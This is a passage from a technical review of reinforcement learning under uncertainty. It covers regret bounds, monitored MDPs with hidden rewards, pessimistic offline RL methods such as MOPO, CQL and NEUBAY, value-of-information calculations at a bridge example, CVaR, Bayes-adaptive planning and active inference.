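Chen and Bowling's method applied to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended it to tasks without a fixed end, such as the driving task, provided the agent is uncertain only about rewards. They prove that keeping regret low in each state separately also keeps overall regret low. The policies then approach the best possible policy for the chosen $k$ and $N$.

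After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-p$, the best policy found so far falls short of that optimum by at most

$$\varepsilon_T = \frac{2U\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + \frac{4U\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $U$ is the largest possible size of a reward, $|A|$ is the number of actions and returns are rescaled to the same range as single rewards. The first term covers the regret that regret matching leaves in each state. The second covers the luck of which models the agent drew. Both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

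The bound is far too loose to explain the experiments. In the driving task, with five actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, its first term is about $45U$ after 100 rounds, but no two policies can differ by more than $2U$. The bound would take more than 50,000 rounds to fall below $2U$. The theorem also applies to the best policy in the sequence or, with a weaker bound, to one picked at random, while the experiments used the last policy. Performance levelled off well within 100 rounds and varied little between runs, which is better evidence than the bound that the method had converged.

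### What the agent must already know

The method allows the agent to be uncertain only about rewards. The agent computes its policy for the new environment, so it must already know how that environment works. In the driving task, it knows that obstacles can appear in the lanes and how the car will move, but not the reward for hitting an obstacle. This excludes part of the paper's opening example, a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, because snow changes tyre grip as well as how the road looks. Uncertainty about such effects is much harder to handle, because the agent would apparently have to consider policies that depend on everything it has seen so far.

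The method also computes a separate set of action probabilities for every state, and in each round it calculates the policy's exact return under all $N$ models. These steps are feasible for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera. The researchers suggest replacing both with neural-network approximations, as others have done for related algorithms. The ensemble also takes a lot of computation. Drawing 20 new models in each of 100 rounds requires 2,000 networks, which took about 833 hours of processor time for the driving task, while computing a policy from them took about three minutes.

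It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on k-of-N CFR, because the experiments compared it only with a greedy policy and with less cautious settings of the same method. In 2021, the researchers noted that other algorithms that guard against epistemic uncertainty might work in its place, but they did not test any.

Because the agent learns nothing from asking for help, it will ask again every time it sees a boot. The agent studied by Liaw and Plaut can also take a safe action, abstaining, for a fixed reward, but it keeps learning from the rewards it receives when it acts. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

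### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

An agent that stops receiving rewards after training is an extreme case of a common problem, in which the task stays the same but the agent can no longer see how well it is doing. For example, a person who scores a robot's work may go home in the evening, or a sensor may cover only part of a building. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of such problems, the *monitored Markov decision process* (Mon-MDP).

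A Mon-MDP adds a *monitor* to the environment. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as a camera that the agent can switch on, and it may charge for its use. At each step the environment produces a reward $r^E$, and the monitor either shows the agent the true value or shows nothing, written $\bot$. The monitor also gives a reward $r^M$ of its own, which the agent always sees. The agent should maximise

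$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\bigl(r^E_t + r^M_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

which includes the environment rewards it never saw.

Optimism, the usual way to encourage exploration, can fail when the agent can't always see its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum, so it takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, learns nothing and does the same next time. To find the better coin, it must first press the button, which earns no reward by itself.

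If some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, the agent may never be able to tell which policy is best, and the Mon-MDP is *unsolvable*. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) aims for the best policy under the assumption that every reward the agent can never observe is as low as possible. Such an agent would choose a path to gold over a path to something that is either a snake or a treasure, if it could never see which.

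An agent that assumed the worst from the beginning would never go and look. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, the agent treats rewards it has never seen as the minimum. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to reveal those rewards. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, the agent values another attempt at

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

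plus a smaller bonus for actions it has rarely tried. This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that the reward will be visible. With $\beta = 3$, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after 10 and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that it probably can't see. The number of "observe" episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, which leaves most episodes for the task itself.

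They prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than this worst-case optimum is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}\right)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $H$ the maximum length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall that counts as noticeable. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The new quantity is $\rho$, the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If a monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large.

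One test was a grid with a treasure worth 1, a snake with a penalty of 10 and some squares with a hidden penalty of 10. The agent could switch on a monitor that showed rewards, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. It learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the squares with hidden penalties, and to switch the monitor off, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. An agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps. The best earlier algorithm kept entering the squares with hidden penalties because it started with a random guess about their rewards and nothing ever corrected it, although starting with pessimistic guesses would have fixed this eventually. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new method did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

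### Plants, cacti and overgeneralisation

Assuming the worst about every unseen reward is safe but wasteful when unseen situations resemble familiar ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) instead uses neural networks to predict the hidden rewards. The agent is a robot that waters plants in a 10×10 room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The task has more than $10^{18}$ states, too many for the table of counts that Kazemipour and colleagues' method relies on.

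In the first version, the robot can ask someone to watch, which lets it see its reward but carries a penalty of 0.2 per step. A robot with a learned reward model asked at first but soon stopped, because it could predict the rewards itself. A robot that counted hidden rewards as zero never stopped asking, because it counted watering a dry plant as worth 0.8 when someone watched and nothing otherwise. When training ran past about 6 million steps, however, the robot with the reward model got worse and started asking again.

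In the second version, the robot sees rewards only in the left half of the room. The task is formally unsolvable because the data don't rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. A worst-case agent would avoid the right half. The robot with the reward model watered plants equally well on both sides because its model did not distinguish plants by location.

The same assumption failed when cacti appeared in the right half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw that penalty and watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. Its input did distinguish the two, coding ordinary plants as [1,1,0] and cacti as [0,1,1]. But a single network still had to predict something for the new code, and it predicted that watering would be beneficial.

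Mohammedalamen and Bowling then applied k-of-N CFR with 500 reward models. In this final version, the left half has both ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot can learn that some plants should stay dry. The right half also has new plants, whose codes never occurred in training. The table shows how often the robot watered each kind of plant per episode.

| Plant | Single reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
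|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, [1,0,0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, [1,1,1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, [0,1,0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No policy watered the other two new kinds of plant. The researchers emphasise that the cautious policies watered new plants up to five times less often than the single reward model while watering ordinary plants more. Most of that difference comes from averaging the models rather than from caution. For the plant coded [1,0,0], averaging reduced watering from 4.01 to 1.23, and moving from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 reduced it only to 0.75. The single-model figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

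Comparing 1-of-10 with 10-of-10 isolates the effect of caution. Caution cut the watering of the [1,0,0] plants by 39% and of ordinary plants by about 12%, so the robot held back more where it was more uncertain. The experiment does not specify whether the new plants need water, so we can't tell whether holding back was right. The robot also had no way to find out. Even if it could have asked someone, the answers would have had no value under k-of-N CFR, which computes a policy for a fixed belief that no answer can change.

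## How do penalties on predicted uncertainty keep a policy close to its data?

The watering robot could move around its room and collect data, even where it could not see its rewards. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards that another policy recorded, and does not act until training is over. This suits areas such as driving and healthcare, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but the agent can't check its guesses by trying them out.

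### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the agent's estimate of each one is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 7 in all but about 1 case in 1,000, so a greedy agent almost always expects 7 and gets 5. Murphy calls this *maximisation bias*. The bias is worst for actions that are rare in the dataset, because their estimates tend to have the largest errors.

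The error also spreads from state to state. An agent usually learns $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return from action $a$ in state $s$, by moving it towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An overrated action in $s'$ therefore raises the value of every action that leads there. If each maximum adds 2 to the error it inherits and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error settles at 18, since $0.9 \times (18 + 2) = 18$.

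*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent that can act corrects an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and observing the result. An offline agent cannot do this, so most offline methods make it pessimistic about whatever the data do not cover.

### Subtracting predicted uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, fit a model of the environment to the dataset and let the agent practise inside the model. To stop it from exploiting the model's mistakes, they replace the predicted reward $r$ with

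$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the predicted uncertainty and $\lambda$ is a weight. Suppose action A has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 3, while action B has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent still prefers A, by 5 to 4.5. With $\lambda = 2$, it prefers B, by 4 to 2. The switch comes at $\lambda = 1.2$, and nothing in the two predictions shows which side of 1.2 is right. The scale of the signal matters just as much. If an overconfident ensemble reports half the uncertainty for both actions, the switch moves to 2.4, and an agent with $\lambda = 2$ goes back to A.

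Yu and colleagues derive a penalty weight $\lambda$ that keeps the penalised return from exceeding the true return, provided $u$ is at least as large as the model's error everywhere. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return by the discounted sum of the model's one-step errors, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to convert those errors into lost return. The agent can then safely maximise the penalised return. For rewards between −1 and 1, a weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is enough. This is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so an estimated error of 0.05 subtracts about 5 from the reward, five times the largest reward available. Yu and colleagues estimate the error heuristically, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their experiments.

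A method from the same year, MOReL, ends the imagined episode whenever uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO's softer penalty lets the agent take a few uncertain steps if they lead back to familiar states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the penalised reward as the generic formula, and says $u$ typically measures ensemble disagreement, which is epistemic. The original MOPO used the model's own predicted variance, which can also reflect randomness in the outcomes.

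### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) needs neither a model nor an uncertainty signal. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the usual training loss:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ is the weight. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the estimated values of whichever actions currently look best. The term after it raises the estimated values of the recorded actions.

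Suppose in some state the estimates are 8 for action A, which the dataset never contains, and 5 for action B, which it always contains. The added term lowers A's estimate and raises B's, each with a gradient of magnitude $0.95\alpha$. The squared error then pulls B's estimate back towards its target, but no term raises A's. A's estimate keeps falling, more and more slowly once it is below B's, and the greedy policy switches to B.

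With high probability, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. The required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes for simplicity that every action appears in every recorded state, which is often untrue of the narrow datasets where pessimism matters most. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the estimates become too low without the term that raises the values of recorded actions.

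CQL keeps the agent close to the recorded *actions*, but it trains only on recorded states. Like the Uncertain Safety Critic, it therefore does nothing about a vase that never appears in the data. A penalty on the model's uncertainty can also apply to new states, if the models disagree about them.

### How the methods stand now

These methods are harder to compare than their published scores suggest. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that researchers often choose settings such as $\lambda$ by testing many policies in the real environment, without reporting how many tests they ran. An agent that had to learn offline could not run these tests. There can be many settings to choose from. The sweep in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes 56 possible combinations of two weights that keep a method called ReBRAC near the data, and one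 of these weights ranges from 0.0005 to 1.

Jackson and colleagues instead trained policies with settings drawn at random from each method's published range, then simulated choosing among eight of them using a limited number of trial episodes. ReBRAC and IQL, which estimates values using only recorded actions, performed best overall. MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which train inside a learned model, ranked no higher than sixth out of ten on the datasets that did not involve locomotion. They also did not beat behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

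Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, report similar problems on a newer benchmark, where MOPO and a later penalty method, MOBILE, scored near zero on locomotion tasks. Their method directly predicts states many steps ahead, and its average success rate over 100 tasks was 14% higher than the strongest alternative's. It still penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded actions. Newer methods therefore outperform uncertainty penalties on these benchmarks, but the leading ones still keep the policy close to its data.

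### What a penalised policy never finds out

A policy that avoids an unfamiliar action never learns whether avoiding it was right. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second arm, so a heavy penalty on that disagreement makes the agent pull the first arm forever.

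In the same test, an agent trained without the penalty tries the second arm briefly, then keeps whichever arm looks better. It earns slightly less than the penalised agent when the second arm is worse, and clearly more when the second arm is better. The penalty also discourages harmless ways of getting information, such as asking, if the dataset contains no examples of them.

### Policies that adapt as evidence arrives

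*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips along a shorter side street. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, while an adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if it meets unexpected conditions. In another example, an agent must leave a room with one unlocked door and three locked ones, using an image to work out which door to try. If it misreads the image, a policy that depends only on the current state will keep trying the same locked door, because a failed attempt leaves the state unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems even the best policy that depends only on the current state does far worse than an adaptive one.

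Computing the best adaptive policy would require planning with a belief over environments, so their algorithm, APE-V, uses an approximation. It trains an ensemble of value functions and gives each one a weight, starting with equal weights. After each step, it multiplies the weight of value function $k$ by

$$\exp\Bigl(-\bigl[Q_k(s,a) - (r + \gamma Q_k(s',a'))\bigr]^2\Bigr)$$

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two value functions start with equal weights and their predictions are off by 1 and 2, their new weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The policy receives the weights as an extra input and learns to maximise the weighted average value, so its behaviour can change during an episode without any further training.

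In the locked room, the adaptive agent often succeeded even when only one member of the ensemble had read the image correctly. The pessimistic agent did much worse, because one mistaken member was enough to make the right door look risky. On unseen mazes, APE-V succeeded 31% of the time after training on 200 mazes, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version. With 1,000 training mazes the rates were 79% and 75%, a difference within the margin of error. Gains on standard robot benchmarks were small. Ghosh and colleagues believe that those datasets rarely leave the agent with several distinct hypotheses.

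### Dropping the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues propose NEUBAY, an algorithm with no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 models of the environment and draws one at random for each imagined episode. The agent remembers what has happened so far, so it can learn to identify the kind of environment it is in.

Without a penalty, overestimation comes back, and NEUBAY controls it by simulating much further ahead. After $H$ simulated steps, the agent adds its own estimate of the remaining return, multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this error-prone estimate is weighted at 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. NEUBAY still uses disagreement, ending a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Stopping much earlier led to severe overestimation and cut the average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks from 80.1 to 22.5.

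Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with different penalty weights, after dividing the uncertainty by its average over the dataset. The table shows average scores on four groups of simulated robot tasks, excluding tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
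| Adroit hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours $\lambda = 0$, because the other settings were the ones that had worked best without a penalty. There are also large differences between datasets that the averages don't show. On hopper-medium, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

NEUBAY's results against other methods are mixed. It had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but it scored below the best pessimistic method on D4RL locomotion (80.1 against 83.6) and NeoRL (64.7 against 73.3). On the full set of AntMaze tasks, it scored 28.8 against 64.9. It is also unclear how much of its success comes from adapting, because a version without memory did slightly worse on D4RL locomotion but slightly better on NeoRL.

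### Reversing the sign at test time

A designer could try to use one uncertainty signal for both purposes, by rewarding uncertainty during training and penalising it afterwards. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues tried this on simulated robot-arm tasks in *UBP2* (June 2026). UBP2, which is not an offline method, learns a reward function from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. While it collects data, its planner adds a bonus for uncertainty about rewards, movements and long-term value. For the test, the researchers reversed the sign of the bonus, turning it into a penalty. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

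| Task | Standard evaluation | Uncertainty penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee Button | 86.2 (3.7) | 51.0 (22.3) |
| Faucet Open | 89.5 (7.9) | 85.9 (20.0) |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 (12.3) | 6.4 (0.0) |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 (4.9) | 30.8 (23.7) |

Success fell sharply on three of the four tasks. Nabail and colleagues speculate that the signal shows where exploring is useful but is not a reliable guide to risk. That is plausible, since a robot may have to pass through poorly understood but harmless positions to open a drawer.

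The test is weaker evidence against pessimism in general. It includes no results for smaller penalties, although the choice between actions A and B depended heavily on the penalty's weight. Standard evaluation runs the learned policy with no bonus, while the conservative version applies its penalty in the planner, so the penalty may not be the only difference. The test also measured only task success, so it couldn't measure the benefit of a penalty meant to prevent accidents.

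### When pessimism is the better choice

Pessimism works best when the dataset is narrow but already contains good behaviour. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality ones with narrow coverage. With narrow data, the models have little data for predicting the effects of other actions. If the recorded behaviour is good, the agent also loses little by staying close to it.

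The choice also depends on what happens after training. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that will keep learning should not rule out unfamiliar actions, because later training often strengthens behaviours the policy already has and rarely discovers new ones. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary and that it suits the safety requirements of high-stakes uses. A policy that stays fixed and can't respond to what it observes gains nothing from trying uncertain actions, so it has a much stronger reason to avoid them.

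To adapt, an agent must also survive its mistakes. The driver on the side street can turn back, but a walking robot that falls may break before it can use what it has learned. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots, so that they rely on the parts of the learned model with the most certain predictions.

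## When is it worth paying for information before acting?

The driver learned about the side street by driving down it. An agent that might not survive such an experiment has to learn by inspecting, testing or asking before it commits itself. These actions usually take time or other resources, so the agent must judge whether the information is worth them.

### An inspection at a bridge

Suppose a car comes to an old bridge that is sound with probability 0.8. The reward for crossing is 10 if the bridge is sound and −50 if it is not, and the reward for turning back is 0. The car can also inspect the bridge first, which reduces the reward by 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time.

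Crossing immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so a car that cannot inspect should turn back. If it can inspect, it should cross only after a good report.

| Bridge | Report | Probability | Action | Payoff, less the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | 0.72 | Cross | 9 |
| Sound | Bad | 0.08 | Turn back | −1 |
| Unsound | Good | 0.02 | Cross | −51 |
| Unsound | Bad | 0.18 | Turn back | −1 |

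The average payoff is 5.2. Before subtracting the cost it is 6.2, and this is the most that the car should pay for the inspection. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, traces this way of pricing information to work by Howard in 1966. For an observation $o$ and actions $a$, the *value of information* is

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

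The value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if no possible answer would change the agent's choice. Suppose the bridge is sound with probability 0.99, so that crossing has an expected reward of 9.4. A bad report would lower the probability to 0.92, but crossing has a positive expected reward whenever the probability is above 5/6. The car would cross whatever the report said, so inspecting the bridge would only reduce its reward by 1.

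At this price, the inspection is worth buying when the probability that the bridge is sound is between about 0.43 and 0.96. It is most valuable at 5/6, where crossing and turning back are equally good and the car should pay up to 6.7. At 0.5, where the car is most uncertain, it should pay only up to 2. An uncertainty signal alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to inspect, because the decision also depends on the stakes.

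### How caution can end information-seeking

The coffee robot stopped asking once it was averse enough to risk. The same happens at the bridge if the car maximises its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the worst outcomes of inspecting first are the 2% in which the car falls, the 26% in which it turns back and another 12% in which it crosses safely. Their average is

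$$\frac{0.02 \times (-51) + 0.26 \times (-1) + 0.12 \times 9}{0.4} = -0.5$$

This is worse than 0, so the car turns back without inspecting. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the average is 1.4, so the car inspects. The decision changes at about $\alpha = 0.42$.

The inspection helps only if it leads the car to cross, and crossing is worth less to a more cautious car. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the inspection is worth 0.5, compared with 6.2 for a car that maximises its average return. When $\alpha$ is below about 0.38, the inspection is worth nothing, because the best plan is to turn back whatever the result.

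A more accurate inspection can restore the incentive to inspect. If the report were right 95% of the time, inspecting first would be worth 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.4$. A designer who wants a very cautious agent to keep inspecting therefore has to make the inspections reliable.

### Planning over beliefs

The bridge is a small *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly and instead receives observations that depend on it. The best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, but its belief about the hidden state summarises all the relevant history. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ with Bayes' rule:

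$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

It can then plan as if the belief were an ordinary, visible state. The highest expected return from belief $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max_a \Bigl[\sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b')\Bigr]$$

Inspecting the bridge moves the belief from 0.8 to either 0.97 or 0.31. Their probability-weighted average is still 0.8, but the car can cross in one case and turn back in the other. The equation already includes this advantage, so the agent needs no separate reward for curiosity.

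Solving the equation exactly means finding a value for every possible belief, which is feasible only in small problems. Wei describes several shortcuts. One, QMDP, assumes that the agent will know the state after its next step, whatever it does. At the bridge, such an agent would wait for free rather than pay to inspect, and could wait forever. An *open-loop* planner makes the opposite mistake of assuming it will never learn anything more, so it turns back without inspecting.

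Other shortcuts gather information when the entropy of the belief is high and pursue reward when it is low. Many cautious agents similarly use a threshold on an uncertainty signal. Both approaches have the same weakness, because information is not always most valuable when uncertainty is highest. Entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5, but the inspection is worth more than three times as much at 5/6.

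### Environments the agent does not know

The car knew the odds and the payoffs. An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can treat the unknown rules as another hidden state. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard model, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (BAMDP). Its state combines the ordinary state $s$ with the history $h$ of what has happened so far. The history determines the agent's belief over possible transition functions $T$, so the probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over that belief:

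$$P(s' \mid s, h, a) = \int T(s,a,s')\, P(T \mid h)\, dT$$

A policy that maximises expected return in this model is *Bayes-optimal*. It explores only when the expected gain from the information outweighs the reward it gives up to get it. Suppose a familiar route always gives a reward of 5, while a new one gives either 10 on every trip, with probability 0.3, or 0 on every trip. For a single trip, the new route's expected reward is only 3. Over $n$ trips, an agent that tries it once and then keeps the better route collects an average total reward of $6.5n - 3.5$, compared with $5n$ if it stays on the familiar route. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries the new route when it has at least three trips left.

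Most problems are too large to solve exactly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and three possible results of each, there are about 62 billion histories after ten steps. The agent would also have to update its belief for each history, which is difficult when the belief covers complicated models.

With meta-learning, the agent does not have to do this calculation when it acts. A designer trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many randomly drawn environments. The network's inputs do not identify the environment, so its return is higher if its early actions reveal something useful for later ones. If the environments are drawn with the probabilities in the agent's belief, the policy with the highest average return is the Bayes-optimal one, although in practice training only approximates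 it.

Wei cites Duan et al. (2016) and Zintgraf et al. (2019) as evidence that such agents explore in a structured way. However, the network learns to explore only in ways that raised the return in training. If every bridge in training was sound, inspecting always lowered the return, so the network learned not to inspect.

### Hidden state created by limited training

Ordinary training can remove useful checks even when the agent sees everything it needs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. After enough practice it reads every training map perfectly, so training favours the map over peeking. But in a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of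 maps.

The map shows where the otters are, but a robot that may misread the map doesn't know which enclosure it shows. This makes the task partially observable for the robot, though not in the usual sense. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. Each episode starts with a random draw of one environment from all those consistent with the training data, weighted by the agent's belief, and the agent doesn't see which one was drawn. They prove that a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in testing if the belief starts from the right prior.

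An agent can therefore easily fail to learn to inspect. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best action under uncertainty can be suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. For example, the best action is to cross at once if the bridge is known to be sound and to turn back if it is known to be unsound, so inspecting it is suboptimal in both cases.

In another task, the agent names the item of clothing in a picture and keeps guessing until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to repeat the same guess forever, much like the agent at the locked door. Training did not discourage this, because the guesses were right on the training images.

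Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels. If it always guesses the most probable label, it never finishes in 40% of cases. If it tries the labels from most to least probable, eliminating each wrong one, it makes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory can't eliminate labels. It does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is, so adding the same amount everywhere is not a reliable substitute.

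Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

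These gains support accounting for the agent's uncertainty during training, but LEEP's policies don't learn which environment they are in. They have no memory, so they can randomize among actions but can't rule one out after it fails.

### Risk aversion over beliefs

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in Bayes-adaptive planning. That total can be low because of bad luck in a known environment (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the environment itself is bad (epistemic uncertainty), so the agent guards against both.

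CVaR's imaginary adversary can now multiply the probability of any complete history by at most $1/\alpha$. Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary can divide this factor between making bad environments more likely and making bad luck more likely within each one. At the bridge with $\alpha = 0.4$, the limit is 2.5. The adversary can raise the probability of an unsound bridge from 0.2 to 0.5, which reaches the limit for histories with an unsound bridge. The probability of a sound bridge then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a factor of 0.625, so the adversary can also raise the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.4, a factor of 4. The average payoff from inspecting is then −0.5, the same as the CVaR.

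Their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures, concentrating on the promising branches for both the agent and the adversary. They tested it on two tasks over 2,000 episodes. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet on six rounds with unknown but probably favourable odds. In the driving task, it crosses a city without knowing how busy each type of road is. The table shows the average final score in the worst 3% of episodes, the worst 20% and all episodes.

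| Objective | Betting: 3% / 20% / all | Driving: 3% / 20% / all |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.0 / 17.1 / 59.4 | 5.6 / 21.5 / 50.2 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.0 / 20.1 / 46.8 | 18.9 / 27.8 / 38.3 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.03$ | 10.0 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 23.5 / 25.4 / 29.6 |

In the driving task, the most cautious agent more than quadrupled its score in the worst 3% of episodes but lowered its average score by 41%. In the betting game, it almost always ended with the 10 units it started with, which means it hardly ever bet. It could have placed small bets to learn the odds, but even those would have risked some of its money.

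The betting game also shows why the agent should plan with its whole belief instead of an average model. The average chance of winning a round is 10/11, so an agent that treats this as the true chance expects to lose six rounds in a row less than once in a million games. Under the actual belief, which includes the possibility of terrible odds, the probability of six straight losses is about 1.9%. A planner that used the average model lost all its money in the worst 3% of games, even though it was meant to limit losses in those games.

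The method needs a lot of computation. At $\alpha = 0.03$ it took about 256 seconds per driving episode, against 74 for the planner that maximised average return, and both tasks were small. A policy trained by gradient methods did as well as the method on the worst 3% of driving episodes after about ten hours of training, but did much worse when trained for the worst 20%.

### Active inference

*Active inference*, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, scores information directly. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest *expected free energy*, which Wei writes as

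$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \tilde P(o)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde P$ is a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so the first term serves as the reward. The KL divergence measures how much an observation changes the agent's belief $Q$ about the hidden state, so the second term is the expected information gain.

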